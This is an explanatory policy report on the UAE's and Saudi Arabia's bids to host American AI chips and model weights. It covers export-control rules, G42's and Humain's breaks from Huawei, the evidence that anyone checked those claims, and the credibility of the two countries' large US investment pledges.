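# The Emirati and Saudi case for being trusted with American AI computing

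## What are the Gulf states asking to be trusted with, and what case do they make?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are trying to become two of the world's largest hosts of computing for artificial intelligence (AI). Both have plenty of land, energy and money, but neither makes the advanced chips that AI models run on. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design those chips, and the United States government controls their export. Officials and state-backed companies in both countries therefore have to persuade Washington that they will safeguard the chips and the American models that run on them, and will not let either be used to benefit China or another rival.

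"Compute" means AI chips and the data centres built around them. A compute custodian is a state or company that physically holds AI chips, and often models, whose misuse would harm another country. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are seeking that role separately, with different offers, and Washington has treated them differently.

### What a custodian has to guard

AI chips are sensitive because their owner can use them to train and run AI models. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations on thousands of chips at once, and running it for users takes more chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its guide to the newest controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), traces American policy back to October 2022 and describes its purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for advanced models with military as well as civilian uses. Worry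 about the models themselves has grown since, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the latest restrictions with the danger of AI systems that help with hacking or the design of bioweapons.

So a custodian has to prevent what officials call "diversion", in which a buyer in a permitted country receives chips that then end up in a forbidden one. In November 2026 the United States imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Johnson also describes American scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company with $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

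The models need guarding too. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model, without paying to train it and without the limits its maker places on ordinary users. Chips need the weights in memory to answer even one question, so an American company that serves customers from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh will normally keep a copy there. Both countries have projects of this kind. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, is building a cluster for OpenAI. Its Saudi counterpart, Humain, is working with Elon Musk's xAI on a site of more than 500 megawatts. According to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), the site will support both training and running xAI's model, Grok.

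American export rules restrict model weights much less than chips. The Biden administration created an export category for certain model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule containing the category, and according to Morrison Foerster, it deleted the category in November 2026. The safety of weights held in the Gulf therefore depends largely on each data centre's security and on any conditions in a contract or chip licence.

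A custodian also has to keep forbidden users off the machines. Customers rent computing over the internet, so a Chinese company could train a model in a Gulf data centre without anyone moving a chip or stealing a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, issued a rule on this in November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said it wanted to treat remote access more like physical shipments. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

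A custodian can do well at one of these duties and badly at another. Counting every chip in a building doesn't show who has rented them, and strict customer checks won't stop an employee from copying a file. Evidence that a Gulf state has kept hold of its chips is useful, but it does little to show whether the state checks customers carefully or prevents files from being copied.

How much of the burden falls on the Gulf side depends on who runs the data centre hall. In a US-operated hall, an American company runs the machines in the Gulf and controls access to them. In a Gulf-owned hall, a Gulf company such as G42 or Humain owns the chips and decides who may use them. Humain does both kinds of business. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that it sells access to AI models itself and also builds data centres to order for hyperscalers (giant cloud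 companies such as Amazon and Microsoft), which buy their own chips. Amazon, for instance, is to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh.

Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports a quota of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, with 20 percent for G42. If that is right, G42 would still get 100,000 chips a year, though most of the chips would go to other operators, presumably American ones.

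### The companies and the officials

G42 is a technology holding group whose chief executive is Peng Xiao, and Core42 is its cloud subsidiary. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, the official body that speaks for Abu Dhabi on these matters. MGX, a separate Abu Dhabi company, invests Emirati capital in AI.

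Humain is much younger. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched it in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"*. Amin, a Jordanian-American executive, joined from the technology arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. By September 2026 Humain had announced plans for 3 gigawatts of data centres and, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), was preparing to sell shares to the public.

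Neither company is independent of its state. This gives their promises some weight, because the people who could order a breach also preside over the company making the promise. But a company's compliance department offers little reassurance to an American official who doubts the rulers' intentions.

On the American side, the Commerce Department makes the decisions through its agency BIS. BIS mainly uses export licences, which are permissions to ship controlled items, and it can attach security conditions to them.

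### From licences to an exemption

Under President Biden, both countries needed licences for advanced chips, and in January 2025 his administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. President Trump's administration dropped that rule in May 2025, the same week he toured the Gulf and announced large chip deals with both states. Nvidia was to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, and the campus's compute would be for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers".

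The deals did not bring the chips immediately. In November, Amin was still on his way to the White House to plead for them, according to Bloomberg's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). The Commerce Department gave its approval on November 19, 2025, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), and authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that the approvals were conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance.

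The announcement did not spell out those requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies accepted strict terms or loose ones. A purchase of 35,000 chips is large, but it is a small part of what the two companies want. Humain's plan with Nvidia calls for as many as 600,000 chips over three years, so the authorisation covered about 6 percent of it.

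The Saudi company Humain had received its first shipment of chips by the end of December 2025. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery to his country. A BIS rule effective July 10, 2026 lets the UAE government and certain companies, including G42 and Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence, though those two companies hold that status provisionally. Saudi Arabia has had no equivalent rule.

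### The Emirati case

Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, makes the fullest version of the case. In an article for Fox News after Trump's visit in May 2025, he acknowledged that "a handful of U.S. voices" had raised security concerns and wrote that his government understood them. He pointed first to the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls under which Emirati organisations that acquire American chips submit to physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. He also argued that the direct involvement of American companies would leave the chips "fully protected from diversion or unauthorized access". *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) contains most of this passage word for word.

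The rest of the article argues from the UAE's record. The country has an office for export control and non-proliferation. It has operated advanced American weapons for more than 25 years, including F-16 fighters and THAAD missile defences. It also runs a civilian nuclear programme under a 2009 agreement with strict safeguards. An Emirati-backed company, GlobalFoundries, makes classified chips for the American military in New York and Vermont. Emirati investors would also pay for data centres in the United States.

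A year later the emphasis had moved from controls to allegiance. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, told a technology conference in Washington on May 8, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." He said the UAE had made a choice and was doubling down on it. As proof, he cited its joining Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI, chips and critical minerals, and its leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, after nearly 60 years. He still called the Emirati controls a gold standard, and cited a trillion dollars already invested in the United States with $1.4 trillion more committed.

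He was speaking about ten weeks into a conflict with Iran that began with American and Israeli strikes in February. In an unusual admission for a speech of this sort, he conceded that his country would have to harden its data centres and "close the gaps that were exposed". Good custody does not remove the danger of attack, since a missile can destroy a data centre even if its operators have followed every rule.

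The ambassador's article, statement and speech do not mention China. The heads of the companies have been blunter. When G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, Peng Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). His later arguments are about openness and reciprocity. In October 2024 he described the Regulated Technology Environment to The National, in *G42 is well placed to move forward as US elections approach* (2024), as a "fully guarded, fully open management system" with direct input from the American government. When the chip approval came through, G42 (2025) quoted him as promising that the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home. G42 also said that the UAE "remains the only nation in the region" to have built on this scale in line with American rules. The Commerce Department had given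 its Saudi rival an identical allowance the day before.

By January 2026 Xiao was speaking of trust as already earned. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him describing an effort of more than two years to establish G42 as "a reliable and trusted partner". The page also includes endorsements from American officials and executives, and describes a new monitoring system, the common operating picture, as a way for American officials to see who is using G42's chips.

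### The Saudi case

Saudi Arabia's case offers less on security and comes mostly from Humain. But in October 2025, while the company was waiting for its licence, Amin said it had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. "I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech in Bid for US Chips* (2025).

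Tareq Amin, the CEO of HUMAIN, usually makes a commercial case: Saudi Arabia has cheap and predictable electricity, plenty of land and some of the lowest running costs anywhere. In an interview with the Oxford Business Group, *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN, on creating innovation sovereignty*, he added "data-embassy frameworks", under which a foreign customer's data could be stored in the kingdom but governed by the customer's own law. That would matter to a bank or a ministry worried about Saudi courts, but it does little to address American officials' concerns about Chinese customers.

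Ministers make much the same argument. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, called the kingdom a trusted global partner at Davos in January 2026. He cited its energy, capital, infrastructure and human capabilities, according to his ministry's account, *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026). These are reasons to expect Saudi Arabia to finish its data centres, but they have no bearing on whether it will guard them.

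The Saudi state has made its larger commitments in agreements with Washington. During the crown prince's visit in November 2025, the two governments signed a defence agreement and a memorandum on AI, and he raised the kingdom's promised investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the AI memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". This is the American government's wording, and it gives no detail on how the protection works.

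The Saudis and Emiratis also differ in attitude. In September 2026, four months after the Emirati ambassador told Washington that his country was not hedging, Amin told Martin that he wanted Humain to be "a Switzerland for open models", meaning models whose weights anyone may download. Martin had asked him about the United States recently cutting off access to some American models temporarily, and Amin replied that open models gave Humain "an answer regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". He openly presented the plan as a hedge. It is a sensible one for a company that depends on foreign suppliers, and no one needs to guard weights that are already public.

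### What each argument could establish

The two states' spokesmen rely on four arguments: they have given up Chinese hardware, they invest heavily in the United States, they are its security partners, and American companies run many of the data centers while American officials can check on the rest. Even if true, each argument could leave many questions unanswered.

Giving up Chinese hardware mainly helps protect model weights, because one way someone might copy a model is through a Chinese supplier's equipment inside the network or maintained by the supplier's engineers. It may also help a little against chip diversion, by ending business relationships through which chips could travel. It does much less to control who uses the chips, because a data centre with no Huawei parts can still rent its machines to a Chinese customer.

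A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in American assets has something to lose if Washington catches it cheating over chips, model weights or users. This deters cheating only if Washington can detect it. Theft of weights is harder to detect than theft of chips, because removing chips leaves empty racks while copying weights leaves the original in place. The deterrent is therefore probably weakest for weights, which are also the easiest to steal. Investment also doesn't deter smugglers or foreign intelligence services that have no stake in the relationship.

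The security partnership is the closest thing to a track record, though it covers only the safekeeping of physical equipment. If the UAE has kept American fighters and missile batteries out of other hands for decades, that is some reason to think it can do the same with chips. The comparison does not extend to remote use, because chips can be rented over the internet and fighters can't. Saudi Arabia also has a long defence relationship with the United States, but Amin and Alswaha have not based their public case for the chips on it.

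American operation and oversight is the only one of the four that bears directly on all three duties, and it reduces how much Washington has to trust the host. An American company counts the chips, guards the weights and checks the customers in a US-operated hall, but G42 or Humain does this in a Gulf-owned one, where the argument depends on the quality of the audits and monitoring. The Emirati promises here are more specific about some duties than others. The ambassador named diversion and unauthorised access. The embassy describes the common operating picture as a way to track workloads and verify who is using the machines, which would help to catch a forbidden customer. The promises cover weights mainly by implication, through general commitments on cybersecurity and a phrase about "securing AI models".

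## What Chinese technology have G42 and Humain given up, and who has checked?

G42 and Humain have both turned away from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom and computing equipment. G42 says it has removed the Chinese hardware it had in its data centres, while Humain, founded in May 2025, has promised never to buy Huawei hardware. There is decent evidence that G42 removed the hardware, but most of that evidence comes from G42 itself or from Microsoft, which owns part of G42. The public record contains no inventory or auditor's certificate to show that the removal is complete.

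### How G42 replaced its Chinese equipment

Huawei supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment, according to *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023). Fortune (2023), citing a New York Times investigation from that November, went further, reporting that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut the tie. American officials believe Huawei is close to China's government and military, which Huawei denies. White House officials had reportedly already raised their concerns privately with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, in June 2023, according to The Washington Institute, a think tank.

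In December 2023, Peng Xiao of G42 said "We cannot work with both sides", but he committed to less at that point than the line suggests. Confino describes a plan to phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, and Xiao said that G42 "simply cannot do much more with" its Chinese partners. His reasons were that American officials and partners had told the company to be very cautious, and that the Chinese firms were "not leaders in this domain" anyway. The second reason would weaken if Chinese AI caught up.

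G42 also sold its shares in Chinese companies. A senior representative told the Washington think tank CSIS, for its study *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, that the company had given up its stakes in ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), xFusion and Honor in November 2023. By February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China".

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. As part of the deal, G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, rather than just buy less of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Microsoft would thus replace Huawei as a supplier. In its announcement, Microsoft (2024) did not mention Huawei or China, but said G42 would move its data platform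 and "other essential technology infrastructure" to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between G42 and Microsoft governs the security side of the deal. The American and Emirati governments were closely consulted but are not parties to it. Microsoft calls the agreement binding and the first of its kind. It commits both companies to obey American and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The announcement does not give the detailed terms, but CSIS cites a report by the news site Semafor that the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and that G42 must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that Microsoft obtained audit rights over how G42 uses the technology. Since this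 is a contract between companies, Microsoft would presumably have to enforce it, while Washington can exert control through export licences.

A G42 representative told CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. A representative also admitted that a sizeable portion of the equipment had already lost much of its value by then, so the true sacrifice was smaller than that figure. In return, G42 received Microsoft's investment and a path to Nvidia chips. Still, scrapping working servers costs money, which makes it better evidence of intent than statements in an interview.

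The Biden White House approved of the exchange. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment in UAE AI* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out. Speaking at a Council on Foreign Relations event in June 2024, Chhabra said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States has a strong military or economic presence. The remarks Lim reports don't address whether anyone had inspected the result.

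A senior Microsoft executive told the CSIS researchers that it may soon be prohibitively hard for G42 to return to Chinese technology, because moving a large organisation from one company's cloud to another's is slow and expensive. The researchers doubted this. G42 has plenty of engineers, and it told them that it wanted to "abstract the silicon away", meaning to write its software so that customers need not care whose chips it runs on. That is sensible for a company worried about relying on any single supplier, but it would also make returning to Chinese equipment easier. A stronger barrier is that China cannot yet make advanced AI chips in the numbers G42 wants. Even so, Microsoft told the researchers that Huawei was exploiting Washington's slow licensing to win Emirati officials back, and Huawei was a top-tier sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024.

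### Humain's promise

Humain had much less to give up than G42. It was five months old when Tareq Amin made his promise about Huawei at a state-backed investment conference in Riyadh in October 2025. Bloomberg quotes his full sentence as "In our case, I will never do that." As "in our case" indicates, Amin was speaking only for Humain, and he could not bind the Saudi ministries, banks and telecom companies that already use Huawei.

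Humain's promise covers equipment from only one company. It doesn't restrict hardware from other Chinese makers, or Chinese software, investors or customers. Humain's other guarantees to American officials may go further, but their text isn't public.

A promise about future purchases is also harder to judge than a removal. Inspectors can visit a data hall and see whether the old servers are gone, but they can't confirm that a company will never buy new ones. Humain has had little reason to break its promise while Nvidia chips are on the way. The promise would be tested if Washington withheld those chips and Huawei offered its own.

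### The Chinese suppliers that neither pledge covers

Chinese technology companies still do a good deal of business in both countries. The main case in the UAE is e&, the state-owned telecom company formerly called Etisalat, which hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019. The Washington Institute counts further Emirati deals with Huawei in February, September and December 2023 and in February 2024. In the February 2024 deal, which came two months after Xiao's interview, e& and Huawei agreed to work on energy-efficient networks, and CSIS quotes their memorandum as including data centres.

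American companies also work with e&. Amazon signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with it in October 2024, and Microsoft runs a computing platform on its 5G network. When CSIS wrote, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 company that was building Microsoft's AI data centres. The CSIS researchers could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's work for e& might touch American-operated sites. Huawei equipment in a phone network endangers an AI model less than Huawei equipment in the same building would, because operators can encrypt what they send over the network. But G42's removal of Chinese technology does not cover the UAE's other large technology companies.

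Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has run data centres in the UAE since 2022. Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* lists one Alibaba cloud region (a group of data centres that serves one area) in each country and a Huawei region in Saudi Arabia. Huawei opened its Riyadh centre in 2023 and planned to invest $400 million in the Saudi region by 2028, according to TrendForce, which cites Reuters. Wildcats and Black Sheep's *How China Is Gaining Ground In the Middle East Cloud Computing Race* (2025) reports Huawei's claim that the centre had more than 1,000 customers within two years, including Saudi government agencies and major financial institutions. The article also describes a Huawei contract to upgrade the networks of the telecom company Zain KSA, and Alibaba's joint venture with the Saudi telecom group STC.

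Tencent, another Chinese internet company, arrived more recently. MEA Tech Watch's *Tencent Cloud plans to boost Middle East data centre footprint* reports one Tencent site in Saudi Arabia, with a food-delivery firm and several games companies as customers. In January 2026, three months after Amin's promise, Tencent announced that it would add sites in the Middle East over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechRepublic's *Tencent Expands Cloud Business in Middle East* (2026). In AI specifically, CSIS mentions growing Saudi joint ventures with Alibaba and the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and a $400 million Saudi investment in the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI.

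None of this breaks either pledge, and a Huawei cloud in the same city doesn't give anyone access to Humain's Nvidia chips. Huawei's presence matters more for American leverage, because a government that already runs some of its services on Huawei could rely on the company, at least for ordinary computing, if the United States cut off supply. Emirati officials openly told the CSIS researchers that they meant to separate from China in AI but keep the rest of the relationship.

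### Who has checked

Microsoft is the only named witness to the removal. Its officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. This testimony is useful because Microsoft's own systems and reputation would suffer if the equipment had stayed. But Microsoft was also defending a $1.5 billion investment before a suspicious Congress, and seeing some equipment removed does not establish that none remains.

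In October 2024, the CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found nothing there that contradicted what the companies had told them about security, but wrote that they could not fully verify G42's broader claims. Old Huawei servers were unlikely to be in a building made for Microsoft. The UAE government paid for some of the delegation's travel, though CSIS says the government had no input into the study.

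Contractors for the US Defense Department audit the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit, according to the Semafor report that CSIS cites. Those audits would not show what G42 has done about Chinese technology in the data centres it runs itself.

Congress tried to check G42's Chinese ties, without success. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that G42 kept up active relationships with blacklisted entities, including Huawei. G42 answered that such partnerships were "standard practice among global technology companies", as Space War reported. In July, three months after the Microsoft deal, the Republican chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar repeated the charge in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). They wrote that G42 and its affiliates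 still had "active ties" to China-linked entities, including some working to evade American export controls. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to examine those ties before Microsoft transferred more sensitive technology. The only evidence their letter gives for the charge is a reference to Gallagher's letter.

Committee staff travelled to the region that same month, hoping to question G42. A committee spokesperson told Alexandra Alper of Reuters that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and cited the chairmen's letter. The embassy blamed a miscommunication and said that it briefed the committee regularly but had learned of this visit only shortly before the staff were due. Saudi officials did meet the delegation, and the spokesperson described them as very eager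 to address American concerns. The episode was awkward for a country whose case rests on transparency, but it isn't evidence that Huawei equipment was still in place.

The Trump administration has vouched for the break more firmly. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, testified at a hearing that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) scheduled for February 24, 2026. When a Democratic member asked about G42's earlier ties to China, Helberg replied that to the best of his knowledge they had been severed, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Gulf business site AGBI. "We did a very thorough due diligence," he said, and he credited the UAE government with "verifiable steps" to correct the problems Washington had raised.

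Helberg had access to intelligence that outsiders lack, so his answer deserves some weight, but he qualified it. He did not say who had carried out the due diligence or what they had inspected, and a step can be verifiable without having been verified. He was also not neutral. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that he praised G42's new monitoring system at the same hearing, where he also told the committee that "we want to export AI chips".

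### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

The CIA may have carried out the closest examination of G42, in secret. The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E*, from July 2026, describes an intelligence operation against the company that ended up helping it. In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades of service, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether Washington could trust G42 with advanced American technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the story, he worked under diplomatic cover and investigated G42's leaders (including Xiao), technology partners, security practices and past connections with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses.

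Gannon's role then changed, and Emirati officials began to learn through him what Washington wanted fixed. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*, also drawing on the Journal, says that when American intelligence found a possible problem with G42's links to China, he gave the Emiratis quiet hints so they could deal with it. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and tightened its compliance, and Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside checks. In June 2024 Gannon flew to Washington with the sheikh on a private plane, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed*.

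This is the only known check by people who did not depend on G42 to show them around, and the Journal credits it with easing American suspicions. The method was probably a good way to change G42's behaviour, but it was a worse way to test the company, because a company that hears which of its links the Americans have noticed can fix those and learn something about what they have missed. No public version of the findings exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened. NDTV reports that officials in Washington were divided over the approach, and some feared handing a major technological advantage to a country they still did not fully trust.

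Gannon retired from the CIA in the summer of 2025, according to his biography at the Middle East Institute. NDTV reports that he now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials. That work makes him a less independent witness today, though it doesn't discredit his earlier assessment.

### The reported transfer to China's military

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China's military then used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the intelligence, reportedly six. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two of them said the technology included software. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the military would use it, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

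Critics of the chip deals have handled the report with varying care. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand in the* (2025) calls G42's involvement "unconfirmed", even though the think tank wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Senate Banking Democrats' partisan *American National Security For Sale* (2026) describes what G42 passed on as American technology, while Middle East Eye's account of the same article calls it G42's technology. The difference matters because re-exporting controlled American technology could be an offence, while sharing Emirati software might have been legal.

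Huawei has long denied having ties to China's military. The Commerce Department still approved G42's first large purchase of chips on November 19, less than four weeks after the article appeared. The Biden administration had known of the intelligence for longer and had backed the Microsoft deal anyway. Officials in both administrations may have judged the intelligence weak, or they may have believed it and decided that a G42 tied to Microsoft was safer than one tied to Huawei. Middle East Eye reports only that officials at the time debated what the intelligence should mean for cooperation with the UAE.

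The intelligence dates from 2022 and Xiao announced the break in December 2023, so the report, even if true, does not show that G42 broke its word. It would show a harm that removing equipment could not have prevented. The usual fear about Huawei servers is that they leak information without the owner's knowledge, but here G42 is said to have handed something over in the course of business.

### People, owners and customers

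Removing Huawei's hardware stops Huawei from using it to reach American technology. Access is still possible through a data centre's staff, the company's owners and the customers who rent its machines.

G42 has the same leadership as before the break. Xiao previously ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm accused of serious privacy breaches, and the Washington Institute says he concluded a deal between that subsidiary and Huawei just before G42 was founded in 2018. Gallagher's committee alleged that he was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that support China's military. Xiao also led G42's turn towards the United States, so his history does not prove where his loyalties lie now. More generally, staff with trusted access can pass on files or know-how no matter who made the servers, and only vetting and internal controls address that risk.

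G42's separation from its Chinese investments is less clear. CSIS cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both firms. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems right, because Tahnoon still has an interest in how those Chinese companies do even though G42 no longer holds the shares. CSIS also points to a Lunate fund that holds Alibaba and other Chinese technology shares. That is weaker evidence, because the fund follows a stock index and would hold those shares whatever Lunate thought of China. American ownership of G42 would address the concern more directly, and TNW relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

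Customers are the hardest of the three to resolve with a single action, because G42 has to check each new one. In documents it showed the CSIS researchers, G42 promises rigorous identity checks, especially of anyone training the most advanced models. One of its executives complained to the researchers that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors. That gives G42 a commercial reason to want lighter checks, but the executive instead called for Washington to set one standard and apply it to companies everywhere.

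## What does investing in the United States prove?

G42 says it scrapped up to $2 billion of Chinese equipment. The UAE has promised to invest far more in the United States, $1.4 trillion, and Saudi Arabia has promised almost $1 trillion. The pledges show that both governments want good relations with Washington, but they are much weaker evidence that either would guard chips and models well, partly because neither has publicly agreed to lose any of the money if it fails to do so.

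### The Emirati pledge

The UAE made its pledge in March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon met President Trump in the Oval Office. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) calls it a ten-year "investment framework" for AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. Ambassador Al Otaiba says it comes on top of about $1 trillion that his country has already invested.

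Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year. The Emirati economy produces roughly $550 billion a year, so the UAE would be investing the equivalent of about a quarter of its national income in one foreign country every year for a decade. Not all of that has to come from income, because Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds can sell assets elsewhere and buy American ones. They could also reinvest their American profits. If the existing $1 trillion earned 7 percent a year, those profits would cover half of the annual target without new money leaving Abu Dhabi. The White House announcement does not specify whether reinvested profits would count toward the pledge.

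The recorded figures are much smaller. In May 2025 the White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion as of 2023, so the pledge implies adding four times that amount every year. Part of the gap between $35 billion and $1 trillion arises because American statistics count an investment as "direct" only if the investor owns at least 10 percent of a business. This excludes bonds and most of the small shareholdings that sovereign funds like to hold.

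But the $1 trillion may not all be investment. UAE USA United's *Celebrating the UAE-US partnership*, a page on an Emirati campaign site, describes a "$1 trillion economic relationship" made up of direct investments and "significant purchases of products and services". An airline that buys Boeing jets supports American jobs, but it doesn't leave an asset in the United States that Washington could seize. Yet the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated Emirati direct investment at more than $1 trillion in its July 2026 notice loosening chip rules for the UAE, according to The Edge Singapore. That is nearly 30 times the White House's figure for 2023, so BIS was presumably using "direct investment" loosely.

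The new pledge has the same problem, because Semafor describes it as covering procurement as well as investment. American companies exported $31.4 billion of goods to the UAE in 2025, according to The National (2026). If all those sales counted, they would meet more than a fifth of the annual target, and most of the trade existed before the pledge.

### How much has the UAE delivered?

Some of the first deals in the UAE's $1.4 trillion US investment pledge were not new. *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, a Reuters article by Holland and Maccioni, notes that the White House did not explain how the investments would reach that total. The Abu Dhabi fund ADQ had announced its $25 billion energy partnership two days earlier, and the state oil company, ADNOC, had disclosed its investment in a Texas gas export terminal the year before, while Biden was president. The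 only entirely new deal appeared to be an aluminium smelter, which its builder, Emirates Global Aluminium, said it had wanted for several years. The smelter is now a $4 billion project in Oklahoma, and as of June 2026 the company was still "advancing plans" to build it.

Trump announced a further $200 billion of deals in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The White House's list includes a cloud project with Amazon, but the $181 billion that the White House expects the project to add is a gain to the UAE's digital economy, not an investment in the United States.

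A year later, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* counted more than $100 billion in "expanded trade and investments" announced since the visit. This is below the $140 billion pace, and it includes trade and deals that companies had announced but not yet paid for. But the council used public data, so it would have missed any shares or property that Emirati funds bought without public disclosure.

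Emirati officials say their investment in the United States is ahead of plan. On June 5, 2026, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington. According to the Emirati press release, UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), they reviewed a progress report that put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". In July the trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg that the country was ahead of schedule, according to TNW. In October Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

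None of the officials gave the targets. EconoTimes (2026) points out that Al Otaiba's letter listed projects and prices without showing how they add up to hundreds of billions. The officials may well be right, because a ten-year plan can start slowly. For example, the UAE aims to raise its American energy investments from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035, and that increase alone would supply about a quarter of the pledge. But outsiders don't know which target the officials mean, and a country can beat a first-year target of $50 billion while falling far behind a pace of $140 billion a year.

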